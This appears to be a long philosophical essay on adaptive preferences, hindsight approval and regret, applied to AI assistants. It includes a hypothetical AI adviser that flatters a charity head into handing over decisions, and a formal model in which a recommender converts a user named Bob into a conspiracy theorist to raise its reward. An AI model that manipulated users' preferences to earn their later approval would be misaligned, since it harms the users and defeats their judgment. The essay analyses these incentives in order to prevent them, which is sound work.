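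Such trade-offs may not be adaptive preferences at all. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and arranges for her to marry a financially stable man. It argues, against Khader's classification, that paradigm cases of forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences. The reviewer of Khader's book similarly asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive when only the available choices are bad. That seems right, and it matters for any machine looking for corrupted wants, because the mother needs food and trying to correct what she wants wouldn't help her.

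Khader proposes that outsiders begin with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with the people concerned what it means in their lives. If a woman's choice is rational given her options, Khader would change the options and leave her preference alone. She admits that her approach has difficulty with people who still don't prefer to flourish after the discussion.

Khader's definition is little help in judging the charity head, who is well fed, safe and respected. Handing over hard decisions hardly threatens basic flourishing, so by that definition her want isn't adaptive, even if a year of praise produced it. Flattery can distort the wants of people who lack nothing basic, but Khader's theory is about severe deprivation and wasn't designed for such cases.

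### Women who bargain and disabled people who are content

In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan objects to two stereotypes that outsiders hold of the women they want to help: the prisoner of patriarchy, who has its practices forced on her, and the dupe of patriarchy, who fully believes in them. Narayan thinks that most women are neither. The Pirzada women of Delhi, members of a Muslim community who veil and live in partial seclusion, complain that the burqa is hot and makes it hard to get about. They also value the modesty and social standing it signals, and they know what they would lose by going without it. Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy, where the options come in bundles and a woman can't have the respectability without the veil.

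Many people seem to judge such choices as Narayan does. *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence. Participants often said that she had adapted to it, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Their answers count against assuming that anyone who accepts bad treatment must have something wrong with her mind, though they don't show that staying is good for the woman.

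Narayan's reply leaves room for an outside standard, but one that applies to the women's options rather than their wants. She can hold that the bundle of options offered to the Pirzada women is unjust without calling their wants corrupted, and that a woman's choice among those options still deserves respect.

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that they wouldn't want a cure. Others often dismiss this as adaptation. In "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), the philosopher of disability Elizabeth Barnes argues that this dismissal assumes what it is supposed to prove, that being disabled makes a life worse. Everyone adjusts to options they lack, but nobody discounts a man's contentment with never bearing a child. People treat a disabled person's contentment differently only because they have already decided that her condition is bad. Nothing she says can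 then change their minds, because they count her complaints as evidence for their view and dismiss her contentment as adaptation.

This is awkward for Nussbaum, whose list includes being able to use the senses. On a strict reading, a deaf woman lacks part of a central capability however well her life is going. It is less awkward for Sen's example of the widows, because nobody in that dispute thought illness was just another way to live, and nothing suggests that the widows valued it; they said they were well. An outside standard can correct someone's report about a fact more safely than it can correct her view of what makes a life good, though many cases, including the charity head's, involve both.

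### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this position to AI. They observe that when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. An AI system told to satisfy that person's preferences has no way to choose between the two sets. They conclude that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role and treat preferences as information about what people value.

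They think developers already do this to some extent without describing it that way. The people who rate chatbot answers judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, much as a driving examiner judges whether someone drives safely. Raters don't usually say what they personally want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal general-purpose assistant. It doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, or refuse to help.

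Role norms apply to the adviser's conduct, which is easier to examine than the charity head's mind. The flattering adviser had broken any reasonable norm for advisers by the second month. We can judge this without knowing whether the charity head would come to regret delegating, or how she would react to a summary of the conversations. This is an advantage over the other three views, which all depend on reading her attitudes correctly.

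The norms help less once a person's wants have already been corrupted. Suppose the trustees replace the flattering adviser with one that fully meets the ideal, and it now serves a woman who sincerely wants to hand over every hard decision. Respecting her autonomy seems to require taking those decisions for her. But if her values were different a year ago, respecting those earlier values might require something else, and which of her selves should prevail is a separate question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the assistant should allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, and acknowledge that it isn't obvious which changes qualify.

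### Who writes the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate its norms. They reject simply adding up everyone's preferences. If most people rating a chatbot's answers don't notice antisemitic tropes, for example, a system trained on the majority's ratings will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to choose raters from the people the harm would affect most. Where real negotiation is impractical, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. These should be norms that nobody could reasonably reject.

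But agreement is also an attitude. Sen describes households in which women get less food and medical care, and everyone, including the women, regards the division as natural and legitimate. If such a household negotiated norms for its AI assistant, it might well agree on norms that kept the division in place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this objection by requiring fair conditions for the agreement, but somebody has to judge which conditions are fair. The standard therefore still depends on people's attitudes, though not on any one person's. It is still useful, because an adviser that has spent a year flattering the charity head hasn't necessarily flattered her trustees, her staff or the people in the shelters, and they can notice things she no longer can.

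Even a good standard of welfare doesn't settle when to override her. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of her goals, which may not include her own well-being. The charity head might knowingly exhaust herself for the sake of the shelters. An AI that judged her wants by their effect on her health would mistake this sacrifice for a corrupted want. Sen warns against treating women as passive recipients of help when they are agents, and the warning applies equally to how people are treated by an AI designed to help them.

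An AI can reduce the risk of replacing her values with its own by using the outside standard to protect her ability to choose, while leaving the choice to her. The trustees could tell the new adviser to show her the full record of past decisions and have her prepare one budget a year without help. If she still wanted to delegate after that, the adviser would accept her decision. This approach draws on Nussbaum's distinction between having a capability and using it, and on Khader's preference for working things out with the person concerned. It would still be an imposition, because she didn't ask for it.

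Whether the imposition is justified depends partly on who has authority over the decision. The trustees are responsible for the charity, and its money isn't hers, so they may insist that she make certain decisions herself even if she sincerely wants the adviser to make them. They have no authority over decisions about her marriage or friendships. If she wanted to leave those decisions to an AI too, and it refused because its developer thought a good life required her to make them herself, the developer's values would have replaced hers.

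## Whose verdict counts when earlier and later selves disagree

A year ago the charity head wanted to make the hard decisions herself, and now she is glad that the adviser makes them. An AI that serves her can't follow both verdicts. One obvious reason to follow the later one is that she has lived with the results. People often make decisions by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks this reasoning is usually good but can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable and nobody has manipulated anyone.

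### Glad either way

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad he exists. But Harman thinks the girl should wait, because her life will go much better if she has children when she is older.

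In some cases, later gladness clearly proves nothing. A drug might make someone happy with terrible choices, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that an expensive expedition was worth it. The young mother's gladness is different because it comes from an attachment she didn't have when she made the choice. She can admit that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away.

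Harman uses such cases to argue against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be a worse judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what a person can reasonably prefer changes as she comes to love people and as her own character develops.

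Harman's other main example is more contested. The parents of a deaf baby can choose an implant that would let him hear. If they refuse it, deafness will shape his character and friendships, and they will love the man he becomes and be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes deafness takes more from a life than it adds. Barnes, who objects to dismissing disabled people's contentment as adaptation, would want an argument for that belief. But Harman doesn't dismiss their contentment. She thinks deaf adults can reasonably prefer their lives as they are, but that their preference doesn't settle what parents should choose for a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped.

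Whether a girl conceives at fourteen or waits until her twenties, she would love the child she had and be glad of her choice, so her future gladness supports both options. Harman argues that conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable. Choosing whichever option would make a person gladder doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. A machine that tried to produce the strongest possible approval would therefore encourage her to have it.

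Gladness is good evidence for a choice when the merits of the choice explain it. The fact that things would go better if Harman worked on the evening of the film explained both why she should work and why she would be glad she had. Her gladness is poor evidence if she knows that something else explains it, such as love for someone, or being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

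Suppose that nobody ever flattered the charity head. With her afternoons free, she got to know the people in the shelters, and she can't now wish she had never met them. Her gladness came about honestly and would pass Christman's test. It still doesn't show that the adviser decided better than she would have, because she would be glad of those friendships even if the shelters had been badly run. An endorsement can therefore be free of corruption and still give little evidence of whether the choice was right.

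Regret may be less exposed to this problem. Harman considers the principle that a person should do something if she would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. The cases above don't refute this principle, because the person in them would be glad either way. A counterexample would need an aversion that makes it reasonable to regret the right choice, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of the wrong one. Harman considers a right choice that leads to torture, but doubts that regretting the choice would be reasonable if it really was best. She leaves open whether such aversions exist.

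An adviser can also cause the gladness it predicts, which makes the argument from later gladness easier to abuse when one party decides for another. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines the appeal to "you'll be glad I did it" in decisions that may change who another person becomes, and argues that this appeal has limits.

### Averaging the selves

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change what a person values and that she can't properly imagine beforehand. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back, but they are judging as vampires. Someone who is still human can't tell from their enthusiasm whether becoming a vampire is a good choice or would only give her the tastes that make it seem good.

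Paul thinks a person can't make such a choice rationally by imagining how much she would enjoy each life. She might choose by whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. Because that is a present desire, a machine could ask about it before changing anything. The adviser would then have to tell the charity head that a year of delegating might change what she wants. She could reasonably agree to find out, but that wouldn't give the adviser permission to flatter her.

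Some philosophers who trace a person's reasons to her desires think that only her current desires are a fundamental source of reasons. On this view, her future approval of a choice does not by itself give her a reason to make it. Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that future reasons do sometimes have authority over a present decision. If they do, we also need an account of how much authority they have.

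Richard Pettigrew proposes an answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group and takes a weighted average of their values. In simplified form, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o)$$

where $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ gives to the outcome and $w_i$ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. This avoids handing the whole decision to whichever self happens to speak last.

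Suppose the charity head's past, present and future selves have equal weights, and each would rate keeping the decisions herself at 5 out of 10. Her past self rates delegating at 2 and her present self at 4. If she delegates to an honest adviser, her future self will rate it at 6. The average for delegating is then 4, so she should keep the decisions. If a flattering adviser would instead bring her future self's rating to 10, the average rises to about 5.3, and she should delegate.

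Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a manufactured self without removing it, and an adviser can still outweigh two doubtful selves by making the third enthusiastic enough. Giving the flattered self less weight would prevent this in the example, but we can justify that only if we already believe that flattery makes her judgment less trustworthy, which is the historical view's claim.

### Nudges that create their own approval

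Economists have had much the same argument about nudges, which are changes to how options are presented that leave people free to choose any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008), say they aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden asked what "as judged by themselves" means.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings of people's own judgments in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*. The first is the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The second is the judgments people actually hold but fail to act on. For example, when Thaler took away a bowl of cashews before dinner, his guests thanked him, so they evidently wanted him to.

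The cashew reading respects people's own judgment but covers few cases. A man who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible isn't acting against his own judgment. Anyone who says he wants a nudge towards salad has to appeal to what he would choose if he were ideally rational. Sugden objects that this treats each person as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an inner agent exists. Writers who rely on this model tend to decide first that a choice is bad for people and then infer that those who made it must have made an error.

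Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied by sorting nudges into three groups. In the first, the nudge helps someone do what he already wants, as when a doctor texts a forgetful patient to take his medicine. In the second, it helps someone with a self-control problem that he admits to having. Earlier and later selves agree in these two groups, so it doesn't matter which one judges.

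Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people belong in the second group. In a preliminary online survey of about 200 people, Sunstein found that 70% admitted to a self-control problem. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answered that the question covered every part of life and every problem, however small. It also began with the statement that many people believe they have such a problem, which was itself a nudge. He suggested counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves, and cited news that customers of a betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. The phone study by Allcott and colleagues, in which 78% of those offered time limits kept using them, suggests that the answer depends heavily on the temptation and on who takes part.

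Sunstein's third group contains the cases that matter most for corrupted wants. Mary's employer or insurer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started in an expensive plan with broad cover, she would have liked that just as much. Thomas has a serious illness and can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it after his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by having it, he would have followed that advice too.

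Sunstein concedes that people's own judgments can't determine which nudge to choose here, since Mary and Thomas will approve of either. He proposes asking directly what is good for them, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide actively. But he thinks people's judgments can still rule out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts salad at the front and a customer chooses it but dislikes it, the nudge has failed. This test limits designers who can't control what people come to like, but it hardly restricts the flattering adviser, who can. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

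Sugden argues that if Thomas's judgment depends on how someone presents the operation, it can't also determine how they ought to present it. The judgment also may not last, since Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks shortly before the surgery and wish he had refused. A machine therefore has a reason to ask him the same question under more than one description. If his answer changes with the description, his approval is weak evidence about the operation. The test would reveal less about the charity head, because a year of praise may have changed what she cares about so thoroughly that she gives the same answer under every description.

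### Bob and his three judges

Carroll and colleagues model the disagreement between selves mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The function that determines the reward is normally fixed, but in their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the machine's actions can change it.

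The model has states $s$, actions $a$ and a set $\Theta$ of possible versions of the person. Each version $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. When the machine acts, a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next version of the person. Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ a cognitive state because it includes anything that affects how the person scores an action, such as beliefs and emotions. The model therefore doesn't by itself distinguish someone who has learned a fact from someone whose values have changed.

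Over $H$ steps, the machine could maximise the expected value of any of these totals:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

In the first total, the self at each moment scores that moment. In the second, the final self scores every moment, and in the third, the initial self does. The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$.

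The case of Bob shows how much the subscript matters. A system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As before, he scores conspiracy content at −100 until it converts him and at 100 afterward. He scores being left alone at 10 before his conversion and at −100 after it. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. The table gives his totals over three steps.

| Bob at the start | Whose scores count | Show content every time | Leave him alone | Better policy |
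|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | The self of each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Convert him |
| Unconverted | The final self | 300 | 30 | Convert him |
| Unconverted | The initial self | −300 | 30 | Leave him alone |
| Converted | The initial self | 300 | −300 | Keep him converted |

When the self at each moment scores that moment, conversion scores higher from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed self can keep receiving a higher average reward than the machine could get without changing her, a machine that plans far enough ahead will change her.

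When the final self does the scoring, the first exposure no longer counts against the system. Even with a single step, the system gets 100 for converting Bob and 10 for leaving him alone, because the earlier Bob, who would have objected, has no say. The final self is the worst choice of judge if a machine can shape the judge, though choosing it follows from the sensible idea that people judge best in hindsight. Hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues collected avoids the problem only while the person's preferences stay fixed.

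Letting Bob's initial self judge protects him if he has not yet been converted. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will work to keep him one. If he somehow recovers, it will convert him again and ignore his objections. Asking him again every few months may not help, because while he remains converted he will say he wants more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

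Each of these judges resembles something that developers already use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks rely on the judgment of each moment's self. People who rate chatbot answers do so after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded or flattered them, so their ratings resemble a final self's verdict. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a therapy chatbot to satisfy them serves the initial self. If the user began by endorsing unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage those habits even though he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are loose, and each depends on simplifying assumptions.

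Making the machine plan only one step ahead removes some reasons to influence people and creates others. It would not convert Bob in order to please him later. But a news recommender that planned this way would serve clickbait, because it would count the extra clicks now and ignore readers' later disillusionment.

### The reluctant poet

A machine that serves only a person's initial self can still have an incentive to change him, even though pleasing the person he becomes doesn't count toward its goal. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would dislike living as a poet once he did.

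A machine that follows the initial Derek's values will push him into poetry and keep him there. This turns him into someone who hates the life it chose for him and scores every further step at −10. The machine changed him because the outcome he initially wanted came with a change in his desires. The charity head could face a milder version of this. If she asked for help becoming a tougher manager, the adviser might succeed and leave her with a job that her tougher self found pointless.

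Letting the final Derek judge produces an odder result. The best policy is then to encourage him at every step except the last. At that point he stops being a poet and, because he no longer has to live the life, admires it again. He therefore approves of all the poetry he hated while writing it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table shows what each recommends for the unconverted Bob over three or more steps, and for Derek.

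| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self of each moment | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final | The last self | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | The first self | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the machine | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | The self of each moment, if the machine leaves his development unchanged | Leave alone | Leave alone |
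| Myopic | The present self, one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous | Every self he could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only the constrained and unanimous objectives leave both men alone regardless of how the designer judges their earlier and later selves. The constrained objective does so by forbidding any change in how a person develops, which is stricter than the bounded influence that Kanwal and Tran propose. It would forbid a tutor from changing what a pupil enjoys. The privileged objective gives good results if the designer picks the right self, but it leaves open the original problem of how to pick one.

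Defenders of real-time scoring could call the example unfair. If conversion really were terrible for Bob, he would have scored it far below −100, and no number of later happy moments could make up for it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the unconverted Bob set his score in order to outweigh the converted Bob's. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this forever. Adding up scores from different selves makes sense only if they share a scale, and philosophers dispute whether they do. Pettigrew's average also needs a common scale.

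### Giving every self a veto

The unanimous objective avoids the bidding, because it never compares one self's score with another's. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total that self $\theta$ would expect from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Unlike a ban on influence, this rule lets a machine teach or persuade people if all their selves would welcome the result.

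In practice the selves often disagree too much for any policy except inaction to pass. The unconverted Bob loses 110 points, by his own scoring, each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone, so he vetoes every policy that includes one. The converted Bob scores being left alone at −100 a step, but no self can veto inaction, because it is the baseline for judging every other policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other policy passes, the developers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all.

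Possible selves who may never exist also have a veto, because $\Theta$ includes every version of the person that some policy could bring about. Suppose an adviser could make the charity head so dependent on it that she would resent being taught to read a budget. Even if the adviser never did this, that possible version of her would count, and her objection could stop the adviser from teaching the charity head as she actually is. The more ways a machine can change someone, the more possible selves may object to its help.

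Requiring unanimity doesn't always lead to inaction, and the exceptions aren't all reassuring. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. Every possible Charlie scores this above doing nothing because they all want him to drink more, so the unanimous objective allows it. But the frightened Charlie scores his own situation at −5, while the original Charlie scored his at −1. If those numbers are comparable, the policy has made him more miserable even though all his selves prefer it to doing nothing.

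### Bob's numbers with a different story

People who reject the converted Bob's verdict are relying on more than his scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic, scores nudges at 100, and wants them to continue even when she is tired and won't want them.

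Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so the actions have the same effects and the scores change in the same way. Yet many readers who want the system to leave Bob alone will think that the trainer should nudge Diana, because her energetic self seems the better judge. If one machine might face either situation, any rule that chooses by the mathematical structure alone must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the right answer is to leave him alone and nudge her, the rule will get one of them wrong.

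The verdict on Diana is uncertain because she may have a good reason to rest, in which case a trainer that ignores her is being paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues rate nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. Their argument requires only that the right answers could differ while the numbers stay the same.

The obvious objection is that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two stories, and that a fuller description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept this in part, but doubt that designers could ever list everything relevant and get people to express it as scores. Readers of the stories assume that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is mostly healthy, and neither assumption is about how much Bob or Diana approves. The charity head's two kinds of gladness could also give a machine identical numbers, and people would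 use similar outside knowledge to tell them apart.

The person's attitudes might still supply some of the missing information. The model cannot directly represent a person's desire about changing from one self to another, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding a way to do so could help distinguish legitimate influence. Diana may lie on the couch wishing she felt like exercising. Bob, before anyone influences him, has no wish to believe in conspiracies. If a machine asked them beforehand, they could give different answers, but if it asked only after changing them, both might say they were glad.

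## How well regret tracks mistakes

A person's later verdict on a choice can be wrong even if nobody has tried to influence it. She may regret a good decision because it turned out badly, or be content with a bad one.

Suppose the charity head made 100 decisions last year, and 20 of them were mistakes. She regrets 12 of those 20, but she also regrets 16 of the 80 sound ones. Her regret is useful, because it raises the chance that a decision was a mistake from 20% to 12 in 28, or about 43%. But a machine that undid everything she regretted would undo more good decisions than bad ones. In general, if $M$ means that the decision was a mistake and $R$ that she regrets it,

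$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(\text{not } M \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

In the example, she is three times as likely to regret a mistake as a sound decision (60% versus 20%), so learning that she regrets a decision triples the odds that it was a mistake, from 1:4 to 3:4.

Measuring these rates requires a separate way of telling which decisions were mistakes. Psychologists have mostly run easier studies, in which they keep the quality of a decision fixed, vary something else, and see whether people's verdicts change.

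### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied how results affect people's judgments of decisions. They accepted that a bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision, because it may reveal something about what the decision maker knew. If a shelter floods a month after the charity head signs the lease, her trustees can reasonably wonder whether she ignored a survey. Baron and Hershey therefore gave their participants all the information the decision maker had, including the odds, so that the result would give no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

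In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students read versions in which he or his physician chose the operation, and in which it succeeded or failed. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the result was good. They gave the successful version the higher rating in 44% of pairs and the failed version in 9%. In the rest they rated both the same, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

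In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case, and they found a larger effect.

| Who chose the operation | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

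Telling people to ignore the result may not stop them from judging by it. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they hadn't taken results into account, but all four had. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias among the 44 people in their study who thought results shouldn't count. Most of their other participants thought results should count, so for many people, judging by results doesn't violate their own standards.

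People also judge decisions partly by results that never happened. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, the average rating was 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble but only 9.3 if he would have won it, even though he received $200 in both cases.

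These students rated other people's decisions. Someone looking back on her own decision remembers more of what she was thinking, but she may also want to protect her opinion of herself, so the effect could be larger or smaller. Her memory is also unreliable. Baron and Hershey describe earlier work by Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. If the closed shelter's residents end up on the street, the charity head may regret the closure partly because she now thinks she should have predicted this.

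Good luck also misleads people. Baron and Hershey found that people were more willing to let someone decide for them after a good result than after a bad one. After a mild winter in which few people needed a bed, the charity head might trust the adviser with more decisions, although the weather had nothing to do with its advice.

### Regretting the result and regretting the decision

Armstrong's proposal for learning values from regret distinguished regret about an outcome from regret about an action, and psychologists have drawn a similar distinction. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, propose that regret over a decision has two parts, one that comes from comparing the result with something better and one that is self-blame for having chosen poorly. A person can have either without the other. Someone whose careful investment fails may be sorry about the money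 but think she would make the same choice again. A driver who gets home safely after drinking may still blame himself for driving.

In *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan challenged the common view that people feel worse about a loss they chose because they also blame themselves for it. Their five experiments described imaginary people who had the same gains or losses, some through their own choice and some not. Zeelenberg (1998) repeated the basic design and also found that choice made no difference to ratings of happiness, but it increased ratings of regret. Disappointment seemed to be greater when a computer had assigned the bad outcome than when the person had chosen it.

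So a machine that asks "Are you unhappy with how this went?" may get a different pattern of answers from one that asks "Do you regret it?". The wording matters especially for the charity head, because she has stopped making the decisions. When the adviser closes the wrong shelter, she is more like the person whose outcome came from a computer. She may be disappointed but feel little regret, since she didn't choose that shelter. If the machine counts only regret, her year of delegating could look like an improvement simply because she made fewer decisions she could regret.

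Asking only about self-blame wouldn't solve the problem, because people differ in how readily they blame themselves. Depressed people blame themselves more than healthy people do, as *Decision Justification Theory in Depression* (2017) notes. A machine that treated self-blame as a direct measure of mistakes would therefore rate their decisions as worse.

The comparison part is also difficult because people often don't know what the other option would have brought. Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, reports work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people may feel less regret when they can see the alternative they gave up than when they can't. The charity head can only imagine the year in which she kept the decisions, and some of her regret may depend on how well she imagines it going.

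### Liking what can't be undone

Mistakes that a person doesn't regret are harder to study, because the person doesn't complain. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) found one way that people become content with a choice for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Researchers ran a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student took pictures of things that mattered to them at the university, printed two in a darkroom, and gave one up. The experimenter told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others that the print they gave up would leave for England that night. Some students predicted how they would feel about their prints a few days later, and the rest reported how they actually felt.

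The predictions were the same whether or not a swap was possible. But among the 25 students whose reports Gilbert and Ebert analysed, those who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than those who could. Only one student in the study asked to swap, and the researchers left that student out. The gap was still there about eleven days after the darkroom session, when no one could swap any more, though the statistical evidence for it was borderline by then.

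Students who knew that the choice was final might have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Among those who ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, the students with a final choice moved their poster up by about 0.7 of a place, and the others hardly moved it. Both samples were small, and both results were close to the usual threshold of significance. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a 2016 review, concludes more confidently that earlier research consistently found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. There may be exceptions, since Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, report the loss of satisfaction specifically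 for choices based on quality.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people are good at finding the virtues of whatever they are stuck with, but only start looking once they are stuck. While a choice is still open, they keep looking for its faults. *Keeping one's options open* adds another possible cause. In its two experiments, people who could still change their minds kept thinking about the decision, which left them with less working memory. This helped to explain why they felt more regret, so regret of that kind is a sign of being preoccupied.

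These effects could mislead the charity head about which of her decisions were mistakes. She can't bring back the manager or reopen a shelter whose lease has gone, so she is likely to come to accept those decisions. She could stop delegating tomorrow, so she may continue to have doubts about that. If the dismissal was the mistake and delegating was sensible, she would be doubting the wrong decision. Her contentment is also least informative about irreversible decisions, where mistakes do the most harm.

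### Does choosing change what people like?

Much older experiments suggest that choosing something is enough to produce some approval of it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they liked about equally, and rate everything again. According to Sharot (2010), people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is that people feel cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant sense that their thoughts and actions conflict, and reduce it by deciding that what they picked was better all along.

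If that is right, people approve of a past choice partly because they made it. But Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are a noisy measure of what people like, and a choice gives the researcher more information about what they liked already.

In an invented example, 100 people each rate poster A one point above poster B. The ratings are right on average, but 75 of these people really prefer A by two points and the other 25 prefer B by two points. Everyone then chooses the poster they really prefer and rates both accurately the second time.

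- The 75 who choose A had rated it one point above B and now rate it two points above, a spread of 1.
- The 25 who choose B had rated it one point below A and now rate it two points above, a spread of 3.

The average spread is $(75 \times 1 + 25 \times 3)/100 = 1.5$ points, even though nobody has changed their mind about a poster. Some researchers instead left out people who chose the item they had rated lower, and compared the rest with a group that made no choice. That doesn't help, because the 75 who remain still show a spread of 1 point. A full group of 100 such people who only rated the posters twice would show none, since their average gap stays at one point.

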